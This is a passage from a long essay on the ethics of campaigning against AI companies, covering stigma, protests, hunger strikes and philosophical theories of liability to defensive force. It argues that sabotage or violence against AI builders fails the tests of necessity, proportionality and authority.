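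80,000 Hours replied that it does not mean a listing as an endorsement of the employer, and that it listed OpenAI's jobs because they were relevant to safety and security. But a job board that selects jobs for the good they do will look like it is making a recommendation, whatever its owners intend. Refusing to list any job at an AI company would be clearer, but it might keep a careful person out of a job where she could prevent harm. A recruiter could instead publish its terms, such as listing safety jobs only at companies that let their staff criticise them in public. A company would then know how to get its listings back, which it couldn't learn from a general denunciation.

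### Whether hostility makes a catastrophe more likely

Miller's opponents worry about what denunciation leads to. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a post on the same forum, describes a path from enmity to conflict to catastrophe. People promote enmity, in the post's sense, when they draw attention to hostility between two groups in a way that makes that hostility more likely. Once each group expects to have to destroy the other, neither looks for an arrangement that would suit both. The post's example is a public message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares's co-author, warned the American Secretary of War that the leaders of AI companies would discard him if they could.

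The argument has some force because most plans for slowing AI, including the voluntary pause that Sam Altman has raised with his staff, depend on rivals trusting one another. If the public sees every AI executive as a monster, each of them will find it harder to accept a truce that another proposes. But the post only describes a plausible mechanism and doesn't measure how often hostile words have wrecked an agreement.

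Several replies defended plain speaking. One commenter pointed out that enmity can be one-sided, and that people lose out if they fail to notice that someone is already harming them. Another thought that avoiding the subject would distort the truth. For example, officials who plan for the AI companies to cooperate need to know how badly Altman and Dario Amodei get on. A third refused any compromise, comparing the builders to a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent and has to be restrained.

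The person who best answered that third commenter accepted that people may have to stop the builders, but objected to calling them murderers. A researcher called a murderer may start to think of herself as someone who does such things, and friends who could have talked her out of the work may give up on her. The same person added that "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate in any case. Critics can demand that someone stop without claiming to know what kind of person she is, and they lose little by leaving that claim out.

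### Who leaves when the work becomes shameful

Condemnation might also drive away the wrong people, because shame works best on those who already have scruples. The alignment researcher at OpenAI who objected to the Eichmann comparison also doubted that stigma would work, or that it had worked for animal rights campaigners. This is weak evidence about its effects, since the targets of a boycott usually say that it won't move them.

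Suppose that 100 of Larkfield's 1,000 staff worry about the danger, and a campaign to stigmatize working there makes 40% of them resign, but only 5% of the rest. Larkfield loses 85 people, which may slow it down. But the worried staff fall from 10% of the workforce to under 7%, and the new hires who replace those who left will probably lower that share further.

There is some evidence for this kind of sorting. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2020), which combined surveys and Swiss labour market data with laboratory experiments, found that work people consider immoral tends to pay more, and that those who care least about acting morally are most likely to take it. So stigma probably makes such labour more expensive, as Miller hopes, but also leaves it to less scrupulous people.

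Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the worried staff were achieving anything. Miller thinks they were not, and that they had learned to ignore their qualms because they were paid so well. If he is right, Larkfield becomes slower but no less careful. If the staff were preventing serious mistakes, the company might become slightly slower and much more dangerous. There is too little evidence about insiders' influence to settle this for the whole industry, but what there is gives critics a reason to stigmatize work on capabilities before work on safety.

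### Condemning a company, a job or a person

One participant in the discussion with Miller suggested condemning groups and deeds more freely than individuals. The participant cited a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the deaths of hooligans who torment him, and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. In the same spirit, a critic may call a company's goal evil, or tell a researcher that her work is evil, without calling her an evil person. The participant would call only a few people evil, such as anyone who, on reflection, would welcome human extinction.

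Miller replied that each employee does wrong individually, by accepting a great deal of money to set her doubts aside. He is right that belonging to a group doesn't remove a person's responsibility. But members share in a group's wrongs to different degrees, and a charge against "everyone at Larkfield" blames the cook as much as the founder. It may also be false of many of them. A charge that the company is reckless concerns its decisions, and can be true even if half the staff argued against them.

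In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026), a protester, criticizes Anthropic severely but precisely. Raemon accuses its leaders and employees of extreme overconfidence about recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI systems design their own successors. Raemon also says that the company encourages its rivals to be reckless and lobbies for regulation that is far too weak, but acknowledges that the staff work hard on safety and feel that critics generalize too much about them. The people accused could answer each of these charges with evidence or change what they are doing, which they could hardly do if they were simply called evil.

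### Who may blame, how much, and for how long

An accusation can be true even when the accuser lacks the standing to make it. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes two ways of losing that standing. The accuser may have done something just as bad, or he may share responsibility for the act he condemns. For example, a man who has made a fortune from Larkfield's shares is badly placed to call its staff greedy.

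Quite a few critics of AI companies have lost standing to condemn them, because they have worked for the companies, have urged graduates to join them, or pay for their products. Their charges may still be true, and they can regain standing, as Jacob Coxon did by giving up his job at Anthropic and explaining why. Builders also can't tell their critics to mind their own business, as a couple could tell a neighbour who lectures them about housework, because a risk of human extinction concerns everybody.

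It is harder to keep blame in proportion, because many people take part in shunning. The researcher loses an evening if one friend stops inviting her to dinner, but she loses her social life if all her friends do, even though each has only declined her company. Kutz's principle applies to them as much as to the airmen over Dresden, so each person who joins a campaign to isolate someone is accountable for her isolation. Billingham and Parr's *Enforcing Social Norms* (2020) includes proportion among the conditions for public shaming, along with leaving the person a way back to good standing. An online campaign easily fails both conditions, since thousands of people can join it in a day and nobody decides when the target has suffered enough.

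The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) that shame reduces wrongdoing when the community takes the offender back afterwards, and tends to increase it when the community casts him out, because outcasts seek the company of people who approve of what they did. An ostracised AI researcher has thousands of approving colleagues to turn to. Miller's offer of redemption partly meets this concern, but a researcher who resigned quietly or moved to medical research would not have done enough to earn it.

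Critics should also give the people they blame a chance to answer. Larkfield's safety researcher may have a good justification for staying, and a friend who drops him without asking will never hear it. The friend would do better to keep inviting him to dinner and ask him about it. If his answers are poor, the friend may still end the friendship, since nobody is obliged to stay friends. But recruiting everyone they both know to do the same is a punishment, and it requires much better evidence. The founder, by contrast, makes public decisions with public consequences, so critics can fairly condemn those decisions by name and in strong terms.

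### What stigma has done to other industries

Economists have looked for the effects of campaigns to make several industries shameful. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies with similar companies in other businesses. Institutional investors held about 23% of the shares in the disreputable companies, against 28% in the others. The disreputable companies' shares also returned roughly 3% a year more, which suggests that these companies had to pay more to raise money. The extra return went to investors who didn't mind the stigma, and the companies stayed in business.

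A boycott may have little effect. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* that share prices hardly moved when American universities and pension funds announced that they were selling their shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. When one investor sells a share, another usually buys it, so shareholders can claim more plausibly than scientists that someone else would take their place.

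Stigma seems to have more effect through politics. *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) reviewed earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid. It found that selling shares did little direct damage, but that in almost every case campaigners won laws restricting the stigmatised companies. The review had no comparison group, so the stigma and the laws may both have resulted from a change in public opinion. *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2019) examined about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 and found that as the campaign to sell fossil fuel shares gained attention, so did more moderate ideas such as a carbon tax.

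These findings support Miller's belief that stigma can hurt an industry, but count against his belief that it is faster than law. Stigma appears to work largely by leading to laws, and it can take a long time. Americans campaigned against business with South Africa for about two decades before Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, which is longer than critics who expect superintelligence within a few years can wait.

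The clearest measured success was the American "truth" advertising campaign, which from 2000 told teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived and manipulated people. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) used national school surveys to compare areas where the advertisements had run more and less often. Smoking among the students fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign, or around 1.6 percentage points, a large effect for advertising. But the campaign changed the behaviour of customers, who could simply choose not to smoke, and it attacked companies for deceit that their own documents had revealed.

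Investors in AI do not yet seem ashamed. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside as the shares began trading. If stigma slows AI, it will more likely do so through the supply of researchers, which none of these studies measured.

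### Rawls's conditions for breaking the law

Most of the protesters that day broke no law. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested four who had blocked the front doors, and that an officer said all four would get a ticket and a court date. AI protesters disagree about such tactics. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Fortune that she had expelled the founders of a rival group, Stop AI, because they wanted to break the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her describing her own approach as "democratic change through democratic means".

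John Rawls gave the standard account of when a citizen may go further. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he treats civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, in which protesters show their respect for the law in general by acting openly and accepting the penalty. In a nearly just society, Rawls thinks it is justified under three conditions:

1. It opposes a clear and substantial injustice, above all a violation of people's basic liberties.
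2. The protesters have already made lawful appeals in good faith, and the majority has ignored them. Rawls allows exceptions in extreme cases.
3. If every group with an equally good complaint broke the law in the same way, the result would not be a general breakdown of respect for law.

The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks this asks too much of protesters. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the usual picture of civil disobedience rests on a sanitised memory of the American civil rights movement, and that secret, evasive or offensive acts can also be justified. Ordinary duties, such as the duty to rescue people in danger, may even require them. For example, someone who hid people fleeing slavery had to do it secretly and had no duty to turn herself in.

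Delmas is surely right about that case, but people who fear AI are in a different position. The host made the person hiding in the cellar safer that night, whereas a protester who blocks an office for an afternoon makes nobody measurably safer, so she has to justify the blockade by what it communicates. Most of the people she is addressing also don't yet share her estimate of the danger. Acting openly and accepting the penalty shows them she is serious, and it limits the damage if she is wrong.

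### The chained doors at OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* gives the prosecution's account. Police told the protesters they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

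One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, stood trial in 2026. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The defence had subpoenaed Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). In June the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

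She had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that the judge gave her 14 days less time served, or about a week. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that her term began on 14 August and that she is thought to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group and asked the authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. Rawls thought courts should be lenient with people whose disobedience is conscientious, and a week out of a possible year is fairly lenient.

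Kaufmyn fits Rawls's description well. She acted in public, hurt nobody and told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences. The chained door is a partial exception, because a locked exit can be dangerous in a fire and protesters can block an entrance without a chain.

The first condition is more doubtful. Imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it is a serious injustice, but Rawls required the injustice to be plain to fellow citizens, and experts disagree about how large this risk is. Kaufmyn, speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, also blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. These harms are easier to see than a future catastrophe, but ordinary laws and lawsuits can deal with many of them, which makes the second condition harder to meet.

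Stop AI was less than two years old in February 2025, and few legislators had considered superintelligence. Its members could reply that the danger would arrive before Congress acted. That reply is weaker now that Senator Bernie Sanders has promised a bill and the companies' own staff have petitioned the government. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that researchers and campaigners can warn of a danger for years and be ignored, because powerful interests profit from the technology. That would justify breaking the law if lawful opposition had stalled, but it has been making progress in 2026.

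Even if the blockade was justified, the necessity defence didn't fit it. That defence is for emergencies in which the crime itself averts the harm, such as breaking into a cabin to escape a blizzard. Chaining a door on Saturday 22 February 2025 could not have prevented superintelligence. The blockade was meant to get people to listen, and it achieved this mainly through the trial and the jail sentence eighteen months later.

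### Hunger strikes outside the laboratories

A hunger strike on a public pavement is usually legal, so it doesn't need the justification that a blockade does. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. He gave up after 30 days without an answer. He told Gazetteer SF that his body was beginning to shut down by then.

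Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Dazed reports that several researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices came over to talk, though many more walked past looking at the floor. A protest that accuses people of risking everyone's lives doesn't always stop them from talking to the protesters.

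In late November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike at Anthropic, and it reached its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if the company met any one of them (TechSpot, 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). The conditions varied greatly. One asked Anthropic to warn that AI might kill everyone, which is close to what Amodei has already said. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender also asked the company to stop developing AI and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

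Gandhi, who fasted many times, wrote in 1924 that a person should fast only against someone who loves him, to reform that person and not to extort rights. By that standard, a hunger strike against a company is suspect. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) includes Callender's remark that a fast of 40 days or more would be bad press for Anthropic. Bad press is a legitimate form of pressure, and marches create it too. The special problem with a hunger strike is that it makes the other side seem responsible for a death that the striker could prevent by eating.

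The striker's demand therefore matters a great deal. Asking a chief executive to explain himself in public is reasonable, since he owes the people at risk an explanation anyway. Telling him to close the company or let a young man die is closer to blackmail. It would also set a bad precedent, because someone who believes AI will cure his daughter's cancer could go on hunger strike to demand that the company speed up.

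Some of the strikers' allies doubted the hunger strike was worth the danger. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a discussion among effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money), one participant argued that the protest would impress only those who already agreed and might encourage imitators. Another thought colleagues were too quick to call such protests useless, given how little evidence there was either way. The companies' behaviour suggests that the direct effect was small. Futurism reports that months after Reichstadter's strike, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic to ask Amodei for a public commitment to pause, which he had still not given.

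### When protest becomes intimidation

A protest pressures people by giving them reasons, or by making those reasons embarrassing or inconvenient to ignore. It becomes intimidation when it works by making them afraid for themselves or their families. One test is whether the protest would still pressure its targets if they were certain that nobody would ever hurt them. A picket outside Larkfield's lobby would still embarrass the founder, but a crowd outside his bedroom window at night would lose much of its power.

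In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Altman with the subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. It was a publicity stunt, but he did not have to wonder what would come next, because it happened in front of an audience, at an event where he had chosen to appear, and used a legal process that he could challenge in court.

Homes are different because people can't easily leave them, and children and neighbours live there too. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) the US Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin town's ban on picketing aimed at a particular house, after opponents of abortion had repeatedly gathered outside a doctor's home. The protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, hand out leaflets and picket his clinic, so the ban barely reduced their ability to persuade people. In 2006 an American jury convicted six animal rights campaigners over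 a campaign against a testing company, in which their website had published employees' home addresses and celebrated attacks on them. The campaigners argued that they had only been speaking, but an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2009 because some of this speech amounted to threats.

The same restraint should apply to people at AI companies, whatever their role. It is wrong to publish a researcher's address, follow her home or contact her children's school, even if it would make her resign. A founder has less right to be spared criticism, but his family has done nothing to deserve being disturbed at home. Peaceful intentions don't justify a protest there either. Since the attack on Altman's home in 2026, an AI executive who sees a crowd at his gate can't know that everyone in it is peaceful.

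## When a person loses the right not to be harmed

Blocking a company's door wastes some of its staff's time. Injuring or killing one of them would need a much stronger justification, because people keep their right not to be harmed despite most of the bad things they do. A man who has cheated his investors is still wronged if a stranger breaks his leg. Philosophers have mostly used cases involving muggers, soldiers and firing squads to study how people lose this right. Under the main theories, a person doesn't lose it just by helping to create a great danger.

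### Liability, desert and the lesser evil

In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan gives four possible justifications for killing someone intentionally. The person may deserve to die, if anybody ever does. They may have agreed to be killed, as some dying patients do. They may be liable to be killed because of something they have done, provided that killing them is an effective and proportionate way to avert a threat. Or killing them may be the lesser evil, because it would save many other people.

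Defenders rely on the last two, liability and lesser evil. If three men set out to murder a woman, she may kill all three if she has to, because they are liable and killing them doesn't wrong them. A person who is not liable keeps her right to life, so anyone who kills her as the lesser evil still wrongs her, even if he is justified. To be justified in killing her deliberately rather than as a side effect, he must save far more people than he kills.

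A person also stops being liable to harm when the danger ends, so the neighbour may not break the drunk driver's arm the next morning. Proving that a person has done something terrible is therefore never enough to show that anyone may use force against her.

### Soldiers, munitions workers and farmers

The best-known modern account of whom soldiers may attack comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer thinks soldiers on both sides may attack one another, even if only one side has a just cause, but neither side may deliberately attack civilians. *Just War Theory*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, gives Walzer's two reasons for this view. Soldiers threaten other people's lives, and each has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man" by joining an army.

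Walzer also counts people who make weapons among those who lose the right not to be harmed, at least while they are at work in the factory, but not people who grow and pack the army's food. Soldiers need both, but they would need food in peacetime too, whereas they need weapons to fight. The judges who tried IG Farben's managers feared that if arming Germany made people guilty, feeding its army would too. Walzer's distinction offers a way to blame the weapons makers without also blaming the farmers, though it concerns whom an enemy may attack during a war, not whom a court may punish afterwards.

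He would override civilians' rights only in a "supreme emergency", for example if attacking them were the only way to prevent the Nazis from dominating Europe.

The weak point in Walzer's theory is the claim that soldiers lose their rights by threatening people. Lazar gives the example of Kurdish fighters who rescued Yazidis from genocide by Islamic State. The fighters threatened the men committing the genocide, which did not give those men the right to kill them. But a commander-in-chief can be responsible for a massacre without threatening anyone himself.

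### McMahan's careful driver and sleeping soldiers

McMahan therefore holds that a person is liable if she is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, whether or not she poses it herself. This makes soldiers who fight for an unjust cause liable, but not the soldiers who resist them.

A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. McMahan imagines a woman who maintains her car well and drives carefully to the cinema. A freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because one of them has to die and she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing somebody. Not everyone agrees, but even on McMahan's view, other careful drivers who took the same risk are not liable, because their cars stayed under control.

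He then asks whether people can be liable before an attack has begun. Some soldiers are asleep in their barracks while their government secretly plans to invade a neighbour. They have hurt nobody and may know nothing about the plan. McMahan argues that they can be liable to a preventive attack if three conditions hold:

1. They chose to join the army, and so gave their government the authority to order them to fight.
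2. They would in fact fight if they received the order.
3. Their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war of aggression unless somebody prevents it.

The attack must also be the only way, or at least the best way, to stop the invasion. McMahan thinks soldiers usually meet the second condition because they almost always obey orders. He knew an American colonel who was convinced that the Iraq war was unjust but would have fought in it to the best of his ability. Soldiers who would refuse the order are not liable, so anyone who kills them has to justify it as the lesser evil.

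McMahan also considers a man who, by deliberating about whether to murder somebody, raises the victim's chance of being murdered from almost nothing to 10%. He suggests that even this could make the man liable to be killed, if there were no other opportunity to stop him. Some AI builders also put the risk of human extinction at one in ten, but their case differs because the man is thinking about killing someone on purpose, and McMahan stipulates that nothing milder would stop him. McMahan himself calls such reflections "idle" in practice, because nobody can detect a bare intention and there are usually other ways to prevent a murder.

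### A low bar or a high one

In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Lazar raised a problem for McMahan's emphasis on responsibility. In a modern industrial country, as many as a quarter of the people may work in industries related to war, and many others vote for the government and pay for its army. If a small share of responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, an army with a just cause would be permitted to attack a great many civilians.

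Requiring a larger contribution before a person loses this right protects the civilians, but it also protects many soldiers. *Complicitous Liability in War* (Bazargan, 2013) cites S. L. A. Marshall, an American officer who interviewed soldiers after combat in the Second World War. Marshall concluded that only 15% to 25% of the Allied riflemen who could have fired at an exposed enemy did so. Other researchers have criticised his methods, but even if his figures are wrong, many soldiers work in support roles and contribute no more to a war than many civilians do. An army cannot identify the few enemy soldiers who contribute enough to lose the right, so a high threshold would make almost any war impossible to fight justly.

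Lazar's own solution is that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even if neither group has lost the right not to be harmed. Soldiers exist partly to draw fire away from civilians, so they in effect ask the enemy to fight them if it must fight. Civilians have made no such offer, and neither have people who take jobs at technology companies.

Another way to protect civilians is to ask who made the last choice that led to the harm. Kelly's *The Dissipation of Liability* discusses the philosopher David Rodin's example of an attacker who threatens his victim with a knife that a cutler made. Rodin says most people would not think the cutler liable to be killed, even if killing the cutler were the only way to stop the attack. He suggests that victims should normally direct defensive force at the last person whose own decision leads to the harm.

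Helen Frowe replies with the case of a minister who defrauds the prison system, knowing that this will endanger the public. As a result, a criminal goes free and tries to kill a man, who can save himself either by killing the criminal or by trampling the minister to death. Under Rodin's rule, he should kill the criminal, although the minister may be more to blame. The two examples are compatible because the cutler made an ordinary tool, whereas the minister knew he was putting people in danger. A maker of computer chips with many peaceful uses is more like the cutler, at least until he learns what a customer intends to do with them.

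### The look-out who fell asleep

Bazargan, who now publishes as Bazargan-Forward, tries to escape Lazar's dilemma by basing liability on complicity. A gang plans to rob a bank and kill the witnesses. One member agrees to keep watch from a balcony but falls asleep, and the robbery would have gone ahead without a look-out. Several blocks away, a radio enthusiast who owns a rifle overhears the gang's conversations. The only way to stop the murders is to shoot the look-out from a window, so that her body falls in front of the getaway driver and the gang gives up. Bazargan thinks the enthusiast may shoot her because she joined a plan to commit murder, although it would be wrong to do the same to an uninvolved person on the balcony.

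By the same reasoning, Bazargan holds that a soldier who enlists without duress is liable for what the rest of the army does in an unjust war, even if he never fires a shot. Civilians have not enlisted, so they are not liable in this way. The threshold for liability is therefore low for soldiers and high for civilians.

Lazar finds this chilling. He thinks whether people keep their rights should depend only on what they do themselves, and that Bazargan comes close to letting them be killed for belonging to a group. He adds that if soldiers are complicit in what their comrades do, many civilians must be complicit in what their army does.

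Other critics object to the role of intention. If the look-out contributes nothing, only her intention to take part remains, and an intention that has no effect threatens nobody. Many civilians also intend to do their part in a war, for example by buying war bonds, so intention alone does not separate them from soldiers. If Bazargan also required a real contribution, he would face Lazar's dilemma again. The robbery example is persuasive largely because the gang has decided to kill people within minutes and shooting the look-out prevents it, so it does not show that everyone who joins a risky organisation is open to attack.

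### Rifles without bullets

The dispute about the look-out is part of a wider one over whether a person must help to cause a threat before she can be liable. It resembles the disagreement between Kutz and Gardner about complicity, but the stakes are higher because a person who is liable can lose her life, whereas complicity may call only for regret.

McMahan and Frowe believe that liability requires causation. Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that it does not. In Christie's example, six riflemen are about to execute a prisoner of war unjustly, but only two of the rifles contain real bullets, and the riflemen do not know which. The prisoner has a hidden gun. If he shoots any one of them, the others will panic and he can escape. Suppose he knows which rifles contain real bullets but cannot hit the men holding them. On the causal view, the other four are bystanders,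 so he has to let the squad kill him.

McMahan defends this kind of luck by arguing that a careful driver whose car goes out of control has no more reason to complain than a gambler who loses at a casino. Christie answers that a gambler knows what counts as losing, but nobody has told the riflemen that a man loses his right to life if his rifle turns out to be loaded. One could just as well say that each of them gambled on not being the only man the prisoner could hit.

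Some defenders of the causal view add that a man with an empty rifle may deserve harm, and that this could justify shooting him even though he is not liable. Christie thinks this causes a worse problem, because a guilty attacker's wrong would count twice, once towards his liability and once towards his desert, and his victim could then hurt him more than defence alone would justify.

Christie is probably right about the firing squad. Each rifleman is trying to kill the prisoner, which is much more than an idle intention, and shooting any of them saves him at once. But Christie doesn't say where liability would stop if causation were not required, and accepts that this is a hard question. Even if causation is unnecessary, the defensive harm must still avert the threat.

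### Damage to pipelines as defence of others

Some philosophers have used the same ideas to defend a milder kind of force, against things rather than people. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues as follows:

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many people, now and in the future.
2. Certain agents, such as oil companies, knowingly and wrongly contribute a great deal to it.
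3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others is liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm.
4. The victims, or people acting for them, have some justification for inflicting that harm.
5. Damaging a polluter's property can be an effective and proportionate way to slow the harm.

Arridge concludes that such damage can be justified "pro tanto", meaning there is a real reason for it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

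The argument depends on loosening the necessity condition. Arridge imagines a victim who could stop an attacker by hitting him hard or, because the attacker happens to be very ticklish, by tickling his cheek with a feather. A strict necessity condition would require the victim to use the feather, even with no reason to think it would work. Arridge therefore requires only that the defence be effective, given what the victim knows and how likely each method is to succeed. Sabotage could then be permissible even if a long peaceful campaign would have worked.

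The example does not support such a large change. According to *Just War Theory*, defenders already have to weigh each option by the probability of its results, so the ordinary condition does not require anyone to risk her life by relying on a feather. Also, unlike the victim, who could not have known about the tickling, climate campaigners know that they can campaign lawfully.

Arridge considers three objections to sabotage. The first is that it may injure bystanders, and Arridge replies that careful planning can reduce the danger. The second is that it may turn the public against the climate movement. Arridge answers that a radical wing can make moderate campaigners look more reasonable, and cites research on the American civil rights movement, though other research suggests the opposite. The third is that higher oil prices would hurt the poor. Arridge suggests that saboteurs may not be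 responsible for price rises, because governments and markets come between the act and its effects. But an oil company could say the same about its emissions, most of which come from customers who burn its products. Anyone who holds the company responsible for those emissions can hardly excuse saboteurs for the foreseeable effects of sabotage.

In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, Manson (2024) sets stricter conditions. Sabotage must be a last resort after lawful campaigning, and ideally after civil disobedience as well. It needs a reasonable chance of success, since "futile defense is no defense at all". It must also rest on a value that nobody may reject, such as the right to life. Otherwise the saboteur forces a private moral view on fellow citizens who have settled the matter democratically.

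Manson's main example shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In 2017 two activists claimed responsibility for damaging an American oil pipeline and its construction machinery. They had already tried petitions, hearings, boycotts and hunger strikes. According to a group that supports such actions, they caused about $6 million of damage, less than 0.17% of the project's budget, and delayed the oil by two months. Courts sentenced them to eight and six years in prison. Manson thinks there is a case for what they did, but not a straightforward one, and prefers less destructive methods. The case looks even weaker because the delayed oil can still be burned.

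Manson allows attacks on property but not on people. Environmental harm almost always comes about through machines or other objects, so stopping the object is enough and hurting a person is unnecessary. Killing would also be disproportionate, because it would terrorise the public and give governments a reason to restrict everyone's liberties. Manson adds that if there were no sound way to separate attacks on property from attacks on people, sabotage should be "impermissible without exception", because permitting it would legitimise murder.

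### The conditions applied to people who build dangerous technology

These philosophers' arguments are about wars, robberies and pipelines, so someone who wanted to use force against the builders of AI, or of another potentially catastrophic technology, would have to show that the arguments apply there too. She would also have to show that the threat is wrongful and imminent, that a person is responsible for it, that force is necessary and proportionate and has a prospect of success, and that she has the authority to judge all this. Lazar treats imminence and the prospect of success as evidence of whether force is necessary and proportionate, not as separate requirements. Force against builders also fails the tests of necessity and proportionality, so the case against it does not depend on whether he is right.

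The critics' case is strongest on whether people who build AI pose a wrongful threat, because imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it can wrong them. But a wrongful risk is not always a threat that justifies serious force. On McMahan's account, a careful driver becomes liable to defensive force only when her car heads for a pedestrian. A drunk driver at his car door is already liable to have his keys taken, but he is about to drive, any reasonable witness would agree that he is dangerous, and taking the keys ends the danger. People who build AI may be creating a danger that never materialises, and informed people disagree about how large it is.

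A founder who sets a company's pace and estimates the risk of extinction at one in ten has a large share of responsibility for that risk. An engineer has less, and a canteen cook has almost none. If the threshold for losing the right not to be harmed is low enough to include the engineer, it probably also includes customers and people whose pension funds own shares, which is Lazar's dilemma again.

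AI workers also do not meet McMahan's conditions for preventive attack. They chose their jobs, as most soldiers do, but they have not sworn to obey, and some have resigned or publicly asked the government to slow their industry down. Nobody can assume that they would follow an order that would plainly kill people. They fail the third condition more clearly, because their employers are not planning to attack anyone.

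A mugging is an imminent threat that leaves the victim seconds to act, whereas forecasts of an AI catastrophe range over years and decades. Some critics reply that waiting for a visible emergency would be a mistake, because it may be too late to stop a superintelligent system once it exists. If they are right, that is a strong reason to pass laws early. It does not justify private force, because legislatures and courts can act, and governments can sign treaties, before such a system exists.

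Attacking a builder fails the conditions of necessity and a prospect of success, because builders are replaceable. If somebody injures an engineer so that she can no longer work, her employer gives the job to someone else and the project continues. The attack therefore had no real prospect of averting the danger. It was also unnecessary, because harming someone cannot be a necessary means to a result that the harm does not produce. By contrast, the prisoner facing the firing squad can free himself by shooting one rifleman, and no second squad will replace the first.

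Defensive force is justified only by what it prevents, and attacking an engineer prevents little if someone else would take her place. Her being replaceable is a much better argument against attacking her than it is an excuse for any wrong she does, because she is still the one doing it. Few people at a technology company are irreplaceable, and even a founder has colleagues, investors and rivals who would carry on. The more a project depended on one person, the more her critics could achieve by persuading her or by passing a law that bound her, so force would still be unnecessary.

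Milder means are also making progress, as the staff petition and Senator Bernie Sanders's promised bill show. This counts against sabotage as well as violence, since Manson allows sabotage only when lawful means have failed. Damaging one company's equipment would also leave its rivals free to continue.

McMahan says that to judge whether a preventive attack is proportionate, speculative harms must be discounted for uncertainty before weighing them against the attack's nearly certain harms. He thinks only "near-apocalyptic" harms could still outweigh those of a preventive war. Human extinction is on that scale, so someone might conclude that preventing it would justify almost anything.

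That conclusion rests on confusing the size of the danger with the effect of the attack. An attacker can count in her favour only how much she lowers the risk, and she must also count the ways she may raise it. Violence could lead companies to work in secret, make rivals trust one another less and discredit the people campaigning for a treaty. If it raised the risk of extinction by only one in a million, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, on top of any direct harm. The larger the catastrophe she fears, the worse it would be to make it slightly more likely. Nobody has good evidence that such an attack would lower the risk at all, but it would certainly injure the victim.

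The same point answers an appeal to Walzer's supreme emergency exception. The exception covers an attack on innocent people only if the attack is the only way to prevent a disaster, so it does not cover an attack that would not prevent one.

**Authority.** A woman fighting off a murderer needs nobody's permission, and Lazar agrees that people may defend life and liberty without an institution's authorisation. But he also holds that when some members of a group fight on behalf of the whole group, it matters whether the others have authorised them. A person who attacked builders in humanity's name would be acting for billions of people who had not asked her to, and many of them would be horrified. Her attack would be open to the strongest complaint against AI companies, which is that a few people are making a decision for everyone without their consent.

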